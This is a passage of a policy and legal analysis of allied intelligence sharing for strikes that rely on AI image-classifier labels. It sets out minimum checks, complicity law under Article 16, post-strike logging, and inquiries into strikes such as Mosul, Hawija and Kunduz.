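Before a mission, the government must also tell parliament what it means by the Dutch "intelligence position". If it cannot put its own people into the targeting process or see enough of its partners' intelligence, it has to assess the risk and tell parliament if it accepts that risk. This makes it harder for a minister to say afterwards that nobody had noticed the gap, but it gives the approval team no additional facts.

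The third reform depends on other countries. The Netherlands wants regular partners to sign a letter of intent listing what they will settle before they fight together, including intelligence sharing, information about civilians in the area, reports of civilian deaths and compensation. It was pursuing this in a group it co-chaired with the United States. Just Security warned in 2025 that the United States was rolling back its protections for civilians. The Pentagon's later cuts to its civilian-harm teams suggest that the Dutch should not wait for American leadership.

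The Dutch cabinet says some dependence on allies' intelligence is unavoidable, because a country the size of the Netherlands could never collect as much as the Five Eyes do. This is true, and it is why the terms of that dependence matter so much.

### Minimum conditions for acting on an AI label

D can derive a short list from the Dutch reforms, although they do not mention AI classifiers. D should agree on the list with A and C before the operation and refuse a planned strike if any item is missing.

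| What D must receive | Minimum answer | What A may keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Source and age | Type of sensor, time of the latest image, and whether other reports rest on the same image | The drone's identity, its position and the camera's full sharpness |
| Model version | An exact identifier that matches a test report D has seen | The code and the training images |
| Confidence | How often labels with this score were right in similar conditions, and how many A checked | The individual test images |
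| Known weaknesses | A warning if the season, terrain, angle or type of object falls outside the tests | The detailed list, except from D's cleared officer |
| A person to question | Someone on duty who has seen the image and can withdraw the label | The names of sources |

As Minab showed, the age of intelligence matters even when the target is a building. The informant from Hawija said that a tanker lorry arrived there about a day and a half before the strike. Nobody has established what was in the lorry, but a target pack based on images from May could not have included it. D should ask for the target to be checked again shortly before the attack, and for the time of that check.

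The confidence figure should come with the number of cases it is based on. Suppose A checked 20 launcher labels from winter images and found 18 correct. That is 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97% (the 95% confidence interval). With 180 correct out of 200, the range would narrow to roughly 85% to 93%. D should expect small samples for launchers and ask about them.

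The person is the most important item, and D needs one on each side. A's analyst must be able to answer questions such as "What else could this be?", not just read out the score. D's officer must know enough to ask them and have permission to refuse. The Danish intelligence officer in Qatar had both the knowledge and the permission. The Dutch pilots had permission, but they were trained to fly, not to assess intelligence.

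These five items cover only the label. D also has to ask who is nearby and what might explode, and D's commander should have to deal with an answer of "unknown". If the building may hold 18 tonnes of explosives, an estimate of zero deaths that leaves out explosions does not justify approving the strike.

### The price of these demands

One objection to these checks is that the enemy keeps attacking while they are carried out. Islamic State's car bombs were killing people while the boards met, and Iraqi officials complained in 2015 that the coalition was too cautious. Jumaa Inad, an Iraqi commander at the time and later defence minister, told the Sorgdrager Commission that he would have approved the attack on Hawija even if he had foreseen the result. Asking five questions about every label may protect some civilians from a country's own bombs but leave others exposed to enemy bombs.

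Four of the five items take almost no time, however, because software can attach them when it creates the label. The conversation with A's analyst takes minutes, and D has that time when the target is a warehouse that the coalition has watched since December. For a launcher that is about to fire, D could approve a model version, a type of sensor and an area in advance, so that its officer only has to check that the label meets those conditions. This is riskier than a conversation, and D should reserve it for protecting people from an attack.

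A's worry about its secrets is harder to dismiss. The label should carry only a general warning, so that the enemy doesn't get the list of weaknesses, and D's cleared officer should read the details on A's premises. Much of the rest can go into a tearline. The Americans could have told the Dutch that there were homes next to the site without revealing anything about the CIA's four informants, since the homes were visible in any satellite picture.

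Small allies may not have the staff. The Netherlands had up to 250 people in Jordan, yet for months it had only one red card holder in Qatar, who worked about 16 hours a day. But Denmark, with about a third of the Dutch population, sent the full team. Smaller countries could share an intelligence officer or rely on specialists at home, as the Dutch now plan to do, but they would need secure connections first. The Dutch detachment in Jordan waited three months for secure telephone and email, and still could not exchange images securely with Qatar.

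A headquarters might also stop requesting strikes from an ally that asks too many questions. The Dutch could insist on midnight partly because they owned a bomb that only one other country had, and an ally with ordinary bombs would have less leverage. The best protection is for several allies to adopt the same minimum, so that C gains nothing by looking for an air force that asks fewer questions. An ally that cannot meet the minimum could fly tankers or surveillance aircraft instead, though it would lose some influence. If its government would rather accept the risk and strike anyway, it should tell parliament before the aircraft leave, as the Dutch cabinet has promised to do.

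## Giving an ally intelligence it may use to strike

A's government, like D's, may have to explain D's strike to its own parliament, because A supplied the picture. If the strike was unlawful, A may have broken international law by helping, even if the classifier labelled the target correctly.

The general rule is Article 16 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drawn up by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. A state that helps another state break international law is responsible for that help if it knows the circumstances and if the act would also be unlawful had the helping state committed it. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that Article 16 reflects customary law. A is responsible only for its own help, so it would not necessarily have to compensate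 the lorry driver's family for the whole loss, only for what its own conduct caused, as the Nuhanovic Foundation explains. Whether the strike itself also counts as A's act is a separate question of attribution.

### What Article 16 requires

Under Article 16, A can be complicit only if D's strike was unlawful. If D did everything feasible to check the lorry and still mistook it for a launcher, D may have broken no rule. The article therefore matters less for a single honest misclassification than for an ally that habitually skips its checks or attacks people it has no right to attack.

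A's help must also have contributed to the act. *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law* (Milanovic, 2021) explains that the help need not have been essential, but trivial or incidental help doesn't count. The usual test is whether the help contributed significantly. Coordinates that lead D's aircraft to the lorry would easily meet that test. One photograph among the 100,000 that trained the classifier probably would not, unless it was one of very few that showed launchers in snow.

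For A to be complicit under Article 16, the same obligation must bind both countries, though it can come from different treaties or from custom. If A has joined Additional Protocol I and D has not, D may lawfully do something that the protocol forbids A to do. A is not complicit in that case, because D has broken no rule that binds it. This gives A little protection in practice, because the ban on attacking civilians is customary law and binds everyone.

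### How much A must know

Lawyers disagree most about A's state of mind. The article requires "knowledge of the circumstances", but the Commission's official commentary adds that the state must have helped "with a view to facilitating" the unlawful act. A would meet the first test but not the second if it knew D would misuse a label and sent it only to keep D's friendship, without caring about the target.

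Scholars who think knowledge is enough point out that a state could otherwise sell weapons to a government it knows will commit war crimes, and escape responsibility because it only wanted the money. They also find it odd that an official could be guilty of complicity in a crime while the state that employed the official was not responsible. Their opponents answer that states never agreed to such a broad rule. Governments often help partners with poor records, and a strict rule might stop useful cooperation, for example against terrorism. Most governments have not said which reading they accept.

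Milanovic thinks this is a false choice. On his reading, A is responsible in any of three situations:

- A wants to help D commit the unlawful act, even if A thinks it unlikely that D will go through with it.
- A is practically certain that D will act unlawfully and practically certain that D will use A's intelligence to do so, and A shares it anyway.
- A would have been practically certain, but its officials deliberately avoided the information that would have told them.

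Article 16 does not cover A's officials if they should have worked out what D was doing but honestly failed to. Basmaci and Chappell (2026), in *On Notice*, seem to accept a lower standard, since they argue that the circumstances of a partner's strikes can at least establish "constructive knowledge", meaning what a state should have known. Milanovic's view is stronger, because the Commission considered that standard and did not adopt it. But he concedes that his reading is a proposal about how the rule should work, and that there is too little state practice to prove it.

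Under all of these readings, A has to know what D is going to do but doesn't have to know that it is illegal, so a mistake about the law is no defence.

It is harder to say which officials in A have to know. A state knows what its relevant officials know, but the officer who releases a label may never have spoken to the diplomat who reads reports about D's strikes. With an automatic feed, nobody decides to share any particular label, so the relevant official is most naturally whoever connected the feed or decided to leave it running.

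### The lower standard in human rights law

Some scholars find a stricter duty in human rights law. Milanovic argues that a state is responsible if it knowingly took a real risk that its help would be used in a serious violation, such as unlawful killing or torture, and the help then contributed to one. He finds a similar standard in the law of armed conflict. The reasoning is that Article 16 needs a high threshold because it covers everything down to trade disputes, whereas a rule that protects life can have a lower one.

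The lower standard is unsettled, and it may not protect the lorry driver, because a human rights treaty normally protects people within a state's jurisdiction and the driver is in another country. The European Court of Human Rights has doubted that even bombing someone brings that person within the attacker's jurisdiction, so a case about supplying the coordinates would be harder still to bring there. The UN Human Rights Committee takes a broader view, which covers people whose right to life a state affects in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. Milanovic expects the broader view to prevail eventually. A European country's lawyers could reasonably tell their minister that it hasn't prevailed yet, but they would be unwise to plan a ten-year intelligence programme on the assumption that the narrower view will last.

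If A shares a continuous feed, it can be practically certain that at least one label will contribute to an unlawful strike, even when the risk from each label is small. Suppose each label has a 1% chance of contributing to an unlawful strike. If A sends 500 labels and the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one contributes to such a strike is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is more than 99%.

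No court appears to have decided which of the two to examine. Milanovic's discussion of long partnerships suggests the feed as a whole, since he argues that once there is a clear pattern of violations, the supplier cannot claim that it only meant to support the wider war effort. He cites a British parliamentary committee that found 232 cases between 2001 and 2010 in which British personnel kept supplying questions or intelligence after they knew or suspected, or should have suspected, that a partner was mistreating a detainee. An excuse that might have been plausible in the first few cases would be hard to accept after two hundred.

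### The American boat strikes

Allies had to apply these rules to a real campaign after September 2025, when American forces began to attack boats that they said were smuggling drugs in the Caribbean and later the Pacific. By late August 2026, 68 strikes had killed at least 227 people, according to the Associated Press' *US military says it killed four in strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat* (2026). The dispute was about whether anyone could lawfully attack the boats, and the sources on the allies' decisions don't suggest that AI chose the targets.

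The US government says it is in an armed conflict with the cartels, which would allow it to attack their fighters. *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* (Schmitt, Milanovic and Goodman, 2025), a Just Security article, rejects this claim. An armed conflict with a non-state group requires intense fighting against an organised armed force, and smuggling drugs is not fighting. Human rights law therefore applies, and it allows lethal force only as a last resort against a grave threat such as an imminent danger to life. The US Coast Guard has stopped and boarded drug-smuggling boats for years, so sinking them with the crew on board was not a last resort.

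Knowing a boat's position can help someone sink it, and every partner country is bound by the ban on arbitrary killing. When the article appeared in November 2025, the United States had carried out 20 strikes and announced more. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that no state that shared intelligence about boats or trafficking in the Caribbean could then claim ignorance, even under the strict standard in Article 16. Milanovic told Courthouse News that sharing such intelligence would be like selling a gun to someone you know will use it to kill.

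This seems right for the position of a particular boat, but less clearly right for a general report on a cartel's finances, which might never lead to a strike. The phrase "about boats or drug trafficking" covers both kinds of intelligence.

### What the allies withheld

Colombia acted most openly. President Gustavo Petro ordered his security forces to stop sharing intelligence with the United States until it ended its strikes on boats, according to the Associated Press' *Colombia to suspend intelligence sharing with US over boat strikes* (2025). He also said Colombia would keep cooperating if it had a guarantee that nobody would use its intelligence to violate human rights.

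The British case is less clear. CNN reported on 11 November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected smuggling boats because it believed the attacks were illegal and did not want to be complicit. Schmitt and colleagues date the decision to more than a month earlier. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the report false. According to Human Rights Watch's *US: Other Countries Should Push Back on Lawless Executions at Sea*, Yvette Cooper, the British foreign secretary, would not comment on intelligence but pointed out that Rubio had dismissed some of the reports. Cooper stopped short of a denial herself, and she had an obvious reason not to contradict Rubio, who had his own obvious reason to deny that his closest ally thought the strikes illegal.

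A junior British minister said in December that Britain "has not been involved in strikes". But British defence ministry records show that British personnel served on US Navy vessels in the Caribbean during the campaign (Overton, 2026, *UK military personnel served on US warships during Caribbean strikes*). Both statements can be true, since people can serve on a ship without selecting targets. But a country that withholds intelligence from an ally may still have personnel serving with that ally's forces.

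Canada reportedly told the United States not to use its information for the strikes. In public, its defence ministry said only that Canada's work with the US Coast Guard was separate from the strikes. Foreign Minister Anita Anand said the Americans had made clear that they were using their own intelligence. Human Rights Watch replied that such an assurance is not enough.

People often list the Netherlands with these three, but the evidence for including it is weaker. In October 2025, the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services said they had cut back what they shared with the United States, citing human rights and the politicisation of intelligence. One added, "Sometimes we don't share things anymore." They don't mention boats in the remarks quoted by the House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025). Basmaci and Chappell wrote in March 2026 that all four countries had stopped sharing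 intelligence in connection with the strikes, which is more than the public record shows.

Other governments kept helping the United States. The Dominican Republic confirmed that it had helped locate a speedboat during one of the strikes. Trinidad and Tobago let the United States install a radar, and its prime minister admitted that the radar was at least partly for use against drug trafficking.

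British information normally goes to a task force in Key West, Florida, where more than a dozen countries have liaison officers, according to Dunlop in the UK Defence Journal. For years its purpose was to help coastguards make arrests. In 2025 the information stayed the same, but its likely use changed from arrests to missile strikes. A could face the same problem with a feed it agreed to provide for counting vehicles near the border. It would have to notice the change on its own, because the data would look the same.

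The suspensions did not end the campaign. The strikes had killed 83 people by mid-November 2025, and most of the deaths came later. Withholding intelligence limits A's own responsibility, but D may have other sources.

### The Ramstein judgment

Allies also lend each other bases and communication links, and Germany's highest court has considered whether doing so creates a duty to the people an ally strikes. In August 2012 an American drone strike on the Yemeni village of Khashamer killed two members of one family. Their relatives sued Germany because the United States used its air base there, at Ramstein, to control armed drones.

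*Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (Frau and Brunner, 2026) discusses the court's judgment of 15 July 2025. In 2010 and 2011, the US Air Force told the German defence ministry that it was building a satellite relay station at Ramstein that would also help to steer armed drones abroad. Germany had no objections. The station passed signals between people who were elsewhere, as a shared network does when it carries A's labels.

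The family lost in Cologne in 2015 but partly won in Münster in 2019, when a higher court ordered the government to make sure the United States used Ramstein for strikes in Yemen only in line with international law. The Federal Administrative Court overturned that ruling in 2020, and the family then took the case to the Constitutional Court.

The Constitutional Court accepted that Germany has a general task of protecting basic human rights and the core rules of war, even abroad and even for foreigners. This becomes a concrete duty towards particular people only if two conditions hold:

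- There is a sufficient connection to German state authority, which requires a specific contribution of some weight.
- There is a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate rules that protect life. Weighty evidence must make such violations something to fear seriously, and the mere possibility is not enough.

The complaint failed on the second condition. The court found no serious danger of systematic violations, so it left open whether Germany had any responsibility for the drone operations, according to osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge*. When courts assess that danger, they must give great weight to the German government's view of the law, as long as that view is tenable.

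This deference is the most doubtful part of the judgment. A government that wants to keep an ally happy will usually find a tenable argument that the ally is acting lawfully. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) criticizes the court for missing a chance to make the duty effective. However, heise online's *Ramstein landmark ruling* notes that the court gave weight to Germany's ability to form alliances, and few allies would build a base in a country whose judges might second-guess each mission.

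The Ramstein ruling concerns a duty to protect people under the German constitution, not complicity under Article 16. It is most relevant to C, which hosts the headquarters. One mistaken strike from C would fall far short of the German threshold. But a classifier repeats its errors, and if C's government learned that the headquarters kept proposing targets from labels it knew to be unreliable, the errors would begin to look "systematic".

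### Permission to use bases against Iran

Governments had to make such decisions quickly when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. Spain refused to let American forces use the bases at Rota and Morón for the attacks. Britain also withheld its bases at first, but on 1 March it allowed American forces to use them only to destroy Iranian missiles and launchers that threatened the region. The United States moved aircraft out of the British base at Mildenhall in November, and Reuters reported that they included bombers that had earlier struck Iran. That does not establish where the bombers took off for those strikes, or on what terms. Allies appear to have said much less in public about the intelligence they shared or withheld.

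Britain's condition depended on the type of target. This model is attractive for A, which could share labels for use only against missile launchers, but the condition is only as reliable as the classification. If the software labels a lorry full of irrigation pipes as a launcher, the condition would not prevent a strike on it.

### Conditions A can attach

A has four main ways to limit what its allies do with its intelligence. All four work best when one officer hands a report to another.

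| Control | With a continuous feed | After A's images have trained the model |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case release | An officer can approve types of label in advance, but not read each one | A made its only decision when it sent the images |
| Ban on lethal use | The ban has to follow the label into every merged track and target folder | Nobody can tell which of the model's labels depend on A's images |
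| Assurances from the ally | The promise covers targets that neither country knows about yet | The promise has to cover copies and later versions |
| Suspension | Cutting the feed may also cut warnings that protect people | The model keeps what it has learned |

Case-by-case release is the safest method because A can ask what an ally wants the information for, but it is also the first to be dropped when the volume rises. A could keep it for the labels that matter most by running two feeds. Labels for air defence and warnings would be sent automatically, and an officer would decide case by case whether to release any that a headquarters wanted to use to propose targets. The feeds should have separate encryption keys so that A can stop one without stopping the other.

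A ban on lethal use has to define "use". Suppose A's label only prompts D to send its own drone to look at the road. The drone's camera finds the lorry, and D's target folder contains only D's pictures. D could truthfully say that it didn't strike on A's intelligence, even though it wouldn't have looked there without that intelligence. The ban should therefore cover using the intelligence to direct another sensor towards a target. A release label can carry this condition between computers, but people still have to follow it.

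In deportation cases, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether a promise is specific, whether the person who made it had the authority to, whether the state has kept such promises before, and whether anyone can check. A can ask the same about D's assurances. "We comply with international law" is too vague. A promise not to use the labels outside a named operation, with a monthly list of the strikes that relied on them, is much more specific and easier to check. Schmitt and colleagues doubt that assurances could have helped in the case of the boats, because the United States had openly announced what it would do. But where D's policy is lawful and the worry is about individual lapses, a promise with a monthly list could lower the risk enough for A to continue sharing.

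Milanovic points out that taking such precautions is evidence that a state saw a risk. A government would be mistaken to avoid creating that evidence by not asking for the list, because deliberately avoiding the facts is one of his three grounds for responsibility, and a country that never asks can't know when to stop. A should also be careful about sending its own officers to help D choose targets more safely. They may prevent some errors, but they could turn A's assistance into joint participation in an unlawful strike.

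Suspending intelligence is the clearest control and can do the most damage. In October 2026 explosions shook Kyiv before the air-raid sirens sounded, and President Zelenskyy said that Ukraine had received no warning from its partners about a ballistic missile attack the next day. Military Times' *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv* (2026) reports that President Trump had earlier threatened to cut off intelligence if Ukraine kept striking Russian oil facilities. Trump denied any interruption. Fakti.bg's *Europe increases support for Ukraine over US attitude*, citing The New York Times, reports that American and Ukrainian officials said key intelligence was still flowing. Whether or not the feed was interrupted, people under missile attack depended on another country's intelligence, and that country could use it as leverage. Even a country that suspends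 a feed for good legal reasons may leave the same people unprotected.

A 2019 British defence ministry document let ministers share intelligence despite a risk of harm if they thought the benefits justified "accepting the risk and the legal consequences that may follow". Milanovic thinks the document is right that legal consequences may follow. Ministers may decide that it would be worse to stop sharing, but if the serious violation they foresaw then happens with their help, the benefits will rarely excuse them in law.

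None of the four controls works well on a model that A has already helped to train. This may be less of a legal problem for A than a moral one. Article 16 covers active help, so A is probably not responsible for images it supplied in good faith before D did anything wrong, or for failing to get them back. Its legal position would be much weaker if it then sent new images or tested a new version of the model for D. The training contract should require partners to stop using the model for an operation A objects to, or to go back to a version trained without A's images.

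### Where A stands in the four-country example

A is probably not responsible for an isolated error that occurs despite reasonable checks by D, but A should still find out what went wrong, because it will know about that error next time.

Suppose instead that A's own tests show that only 15% of the "launcher" flags are correct, and A learns that D bombs every flagged vehicle without checking it first. A is now practically certain that D will rely on A's labels and fail to verify its targets. On Milanovic's reading, A becomes complicit if it keeps supplying the feed. Warning D about the error rate would be enough only if D then began to check its targets.

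A could be complicit even if the classifier made no mistakes. If D announced that it would bomb smugglers' lorries in peacetime, every strike might be unlawful despite correct labels. The boat strikes are the closest precedent. A would have to stop sharing the lorries' positions, however accurate they were.

The headquarters in C complicates this because it belongs to NATO, an organisation, and Article 16 covers one state helping another. The International Law Commission adopted a similar rule in 2011 for states that assist organisations, so A cannot avoid responsibility by sending its labels through Mons. In practice, sending them that way mostly affects what A can find out. A may know which headquarters received the label but not which country's aircraft struck the target. A should therefore connect the feed only on condition that it is told which country carried out each strike and receives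 a report afterwards.

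## Investigating a wrong classification

A can learn from post-strike reports that D's aircraft destroyed a lorry, but not why anyone took it for a rocket launcher. To find that out, an investigator has to trace the label back through D, C and A to a program that B's company wrote, which is possible only if all four kept the right records from the start.

### What to record

The entries below are invented, but they cover what an investigator would need in the case of the lorry.

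| Record | Example entry | Who creates it |
|---|---|---|
| Input and its age | Image hash, type of sensor, taken at 14:02 | A |
| Model version | Exact identifier, with any settings changed since approval | A, with B's company |
| Output and confidence | "Rocket launcher", score 0.83 | A |
| Threshold in force | 0.80, lowered from 0.90 two days earlier by a named officer | A |
| Who saw it, and for how long | Duty officer had the target entry open for 40 seconds and never opened the image | C |
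| Changes | Staff merged the label with an older radar track and dropped the score | C |
| Approvals | Name and time for validation, engagement and D's consent | C and D |
| Result | Cockpit video and later reports from the ground | D |

It is easy to forget the threshold, which is the lowest score at which the software flags an object. In this example the lorry scored 0.83, too low to be flagged to anyone in C under the old setting. An investigator with only the label and the score would blame the classifier, but it would be more useful to ask why somebody lowered the threshold.

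The record of changes matters because D's officer may have seen something more convincing than A sent. A label that has lost its score and gained a radar track looks like a confirmed target. The log should keep both the version A sent and the version D's officer saw.

With the original image and the exact model, A can run the classifier again. If it returns "rocket launcher" at 0.83, the fault is in the model or in the decision to trust it. If it returns "lorry", the image, the model or the settings probably changed. A must keep old versions in working order, and the contract should require B's company to help.

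The storage required is a poor reason for not doing this. At General Carpenter's 1,500 targets a day, one 20-megabyte image per target would take up 30 gigabytes a day, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

### Who keeps the record

Each country can classify its own part as secret. A single shared log would be the easiest to investigate, but allies would find it the hardest to agree on because it would show all of them how good A's cameras are. More realistically, each country could keep its own entries under a common event number and send the others a hash of each entry when creating it. The hash reveals nothing useful about the image, but if A later produces the entry, C and D can use the hash to check that nobody has altered it.

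But a hash does not oblige A to produce anything. Before the operation, the countries have to agree that cleared investigators from each country may read the full entries by a fixed deadline, on the owner's premises if necessary. D should also keep its own copy of everything its officer saw.

Governments should keep all this evidence for a long time. Dutch forces attacked a residential compound in Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007, after someone had fired on them from it, and a court ruled on the attack only in 2022. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Investigation into suspected civilian casualties*, the state has to pay compensation because it could not sufficiently demonstrate that the compound had been a military objective. A government that deletes its evidence may lose a similar case, which is a reason to keep a classifier running even for fifteen years.

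### What a log cannot show

The log can establish that the classifier gave the lorry a score of 0.83, but not why. The classifier computes the score from the pixels and millions of weights, and an investigator cannot simply read a reason off them. Investigators can experiment instead, for example by painting over the irrigation pipes in the image and running the model again. If the score drops sharply, the pipes probably caused the error. Heat maps are meant to show which parts of an image influenced the score, but researchers have found that some hardly change when they scramble the model's weights. A language model can write a fluent reason for its recommendation, but that reason may leave out what determined the answer.

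An officer's reasoning, like a model's, is not transparent, and the officer may honestly misremember why they approved a target. Investigators can at least ask the officer what they knew and compare the answer with the recordings. However, they can run a model a thousand times with small changes, which would be impractical with an officer.

An image may have been open for four minutes because the officer was studying it or because the officer had left the screen, so viewing times are weak evidence of review. A record that nobody opened the image is much better evidence that nobody reviewed it.

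### The strike on Mosul University

On 22 March 2016, two Dutch F-16s bombed a building in Mosul, six months after a Dutch strike on a family's home in the same city and a year before the Pentagon began Project Maven. Even a perfect log would not have shown who was in the building. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026) describes the strike in unusual detail.

The coalition against Islamic State had listed two adjoining buildings at the university as a single enemy headquarters. The Dutch attacked one and another ally attacked the other. The target folder described guard posts that kept civilians out, and the planners expected no civilian deaths. The latest intelligence, which came from the Americans, and the damage estimate both dated from 1 February, seven weeks before the strike. The intelligence was within the coalition's age limit, which is still secret. The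 Dutch red card holder saw no gaps and asked no further questions.

The building the Dutch hit was very probably a block of flats for university staff. Families of Islamic State fighters had apparently stayed there for short periods, but most of the residents had left. After air strikes nearby on 19 March, the remaining residents moved in with relatives. They came back during the day, when they thought bombing less likely, to sweep up broken glass and keep others from taking their flats. Two families were moving out their belongings when the bombs fell, at about noon local time. Seven people died: two men, four women and a three-year-old child.

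The air strikes of 19 March changed how people used the building, and by then the last intelligence update was more than six weeks old. A drone overhead on 20 or 21 March might have spotted the families, although the ministry's investigators say they cannot establish that an update would have changed the decision.

A wall very probably separated the two buildings, leaving the flats outside the campus and open to anyone. Shadows hid the wall in the satellite images, so the investigators relied on residents' photographs to establish that it was there. The same shadows would have been a problem for an image classifier.

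Journalists from NRC, NOS and the television programme Nieuwsuur found most of this first. They went to Mosul in February 2023 and published on 30 March, the day the ministry opened its inquiry. In the summer of 2024 the ministry's investigators travelled to Iraq with the public prosecution service. For safety reasons they could spend only a few hours in Mosul, so they invited witnesses to Erbil and interviewed nine, four of them close relatives of the dead. The witnesses supplied tenancy agreements, death certificates and photographs. The people who had lived at the site contributed more than the two visits to it did.

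### Why the Netherlands was not told

After the strike, the pilots looked for collateral damage and saw none, and the coalition found none in its assessment the next day. Both checks were for harm beyond the target, so they could hardly have revealed the deaths inside it.

Airwars, a British organisation that documents civilian harm, reported the strike to US Central Command in 2017. According to a paper of the Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer, Central Command grades such reports as credible or non-credible and can close a case without examining how it chose the target. It graded this report non-credible. It did not tell the Dutch about the report, because it did not normally inform allies of allegations it had rejected.

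One of its reasons was that only Islamic State members could enter the building, as the Dutch Ministry of Defence told parliament in March 2026. But that claim came from the disputed intelligence. An investigator who relies on a classification to assess a complaint about it will usually conclude that the classification was right.

The Dutch sent Central Command the new evidence and asked it to reconsider. In September 2025, Central Command replied that it was still "more likely than not" that no civilians had died, and gave no substantive explanation. It had not answered the investigators' follow-up questions when they finished their report. The ally that bombed the building next door said its footage was too poor to show the damage, and that the ally could share it only through the procedure for legal assistance in criminal cases.

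Central Command's reliance on video was a known weakness. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* quotes an internal US review of 21 cases. In 19 of them, damage assessments based on aerial video had missed civilian casualties that investigators on the ground later found. This is a strong reason not to treat footage that shows no civilian casualties as proof that there were none, although the cases may not be typical and video may not miss casualties as often in general.

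With AI, the mistake could also spread. If A records the strike as a success and adds the image to its training data, the next version of the classifier will be trained on a block of flats labelled as a headquarters. A should not use a strike as a confirmed example until someone has checked the classification against evidence from outside the targeting system.

The ministry's investigators concluded that the staff had followed the procedures, that the target was lawful on the information available at the time, and that in hindsight nobody should have attacked it. The Dutch Ministry of Defence says that prosecutors found no sign of a crime in a separate inquiry. These findings are fair to the pilots, but if everyone followed the rules and seven civilians died, the rules were inadequate. The investigators also say that the Netherlands should have paid attention to the age limit sooner.

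The ministry will now set a maximum age for intelligence on different kinds of target before each mission. A building that is military only because of its current use needs a shorter limit than a missile bunker. The same approach would work for AI labels, which could expire after a period that depends on the object.

### The Kunduz strike and the duty to investigate

European governments have a duty to investigate deaths like these. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life, requires an effective investigation when state agents kill. In *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the Court applied this duty to a strike in a NATO operation in Afghanistan.

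On 3 September 2009, insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base near Kunduz. The insurgents called in villagers to siphon off the fuel. The base's commander, whom the judgment calls Colonel K., had aircraft video and telephone reports from an Afghan informant, who repeatedly said that only insurgents were there. The video matched the informant's description, but it could not confirm that everyone there was an insurgent, because the Taliban dressed like civilians.

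When the aircraft ran low on fuel, NATO's headquarters in Afghanistan said it would send a replacement only if troops were in contact with the enemy. Colonel K. declared that they were, although they were not literally in contact. Two American F-15s arrived. He rejected the pilots' suggestion of a low pass to scatter the crowd, and at 01:49 they dropped two bombs on his order. A log entry of "troops in contact" would have been misleading even though it accurately recorded his declaration.

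The strike killed Abdul Hanan's sons, aged twelve and eight. Nobody has established how many people died in total. Reported figures range from 14 to 142, and the UN mission in Afghanistan counted 74 civilian deaths.

Hanan complained only about the investigation. The Court held that Germany owed him an effective one, because it had kept exclusive jurisdiction over its troops for serious crimes and because international and German law already obliged it to investigate. The Court did not decide whether the strike itself came under the Convention.

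The Court considers an investigation effective only if it can establish the facts, whether the force was justified and who was responsible. The authorities must start it on their own initiative and act promptly. The investigators should be independent of the people involved, both formally and in practice. The family must have enough access to protect its interests, though it is not entitled to a prosecution. There must be some public scrutiny, and where necessary the investigation must also cover the planning and control of the operation.

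Germany's investigation had obvious flaws. The first team, which served under Colonel K., took nearly eleven hours to reach the sandbank and found no bodies. Colonel K. took part in some of the inquiries himself, which the Court said he should not have done. The federal prosecutor closed the case in April 2010 without hearing Hanan.

The judges nevertheless unanimously found that Germany had not violated Article 2. The criminal case depended mainly on what Colonel K. had believed, and the radio recordings and thermal images supported his account. The authorities secured both immediately, so nobody could have tampered with them. Ongoing fighting explained much of the delay at the site, and a parliamentary inquiry provided public scrutiny.

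Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) calls the finding of no violation unconvincing. Three of the judges, however, thought the Convention did not apply, and that extending it might discourage states from opening investigations. Just Security's *Kunduz Airstrike Before European Court of Human Rights* replies that Germany investigated because its own law required it to, not out of goodwill.

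The Court's reasoning is sound for deciding whether one officer committed a crime, but it is less reassuring for a strike based on an AI label. An officer who honestly believed the label will often be cleared, and the investigation may stop before anyone has looked at the classifier. "Planning and control" is better read as including the choice of threshold and the decision to pass on unreviewed labels, but no court seems to have ruled on this.

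After the strike on the lorry, the duty to investigate would fall most clearly on D and on the home country of the officer who gave the order. It is less clear that A would owe the driver's family an investigation. The United States, Canada and NATO itself are not parties to the Convention, but the law of war separately requires states to investigate suspected war crimes.

### NATO's arrangements and compensation

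NATO does not appear to have a standing body that investigates civilian harm or pays compensation for it. After Kunduz, the commander of its Afghan mission sent a team the same day and then appointed an investigation board, which finished in under eight weeks. The team's and the board's reports are both classified. The mission also had its own cell that tracked civilian casualties. In 2010 the allies agreed on non-binding guidelines for payments to Afghan civilians.

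Payment is therefore up to each country. Germany paid $5,000 per person to the families of 91 people killed at Kunduz and to 11 people injured there, without accepting liability. Hanan also sued for compensation and lost in 2016, when Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that German state liability law did not cover harm its forces did to foreigners in armed conflicts abroad. Suing NATO would be no easier because it has legal immunity.

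In 2026, three years after the Mosul families had held the state liable, the Dutch minister apologised to them and offered a voluntary payment, according to their lawyers' account in Prakken d'Oliveira's *Investigation, apologies and compensation for the bombing of university staff in Mosul* (2026). She called the circumstances exceptional because the building was, in hindsight, not a lawful target and the ministry had been able to establish the damage itself. For Hawija, the government has funded reconstruction but refused individual payments. In Mosul, it also declined to respond to the burns of two people who said they had gone into the ruins to look for relatives, because it could not verify their injuries and did not consider them a direct result of the strike.

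A government that pays only for harm its ministry has verified has a reason not to investigate. The four countries could reduce this incentive by agreeing beforehand that D will promptly pay a fixed sum without admitting liability, and that they will divide the cost once they know what went wrong.

### National, joint and independent inquiries

| Inquiry | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
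| National, by the ministry | Mosul, 2023 to 2026 | Has the country's own files, video and staff | The ministry judges itself |
| National, by prosecutors | Kunduz, 2009 to 2010 | Can question suspects under criminal law | Looks for a crime, so it may miss a bad system |
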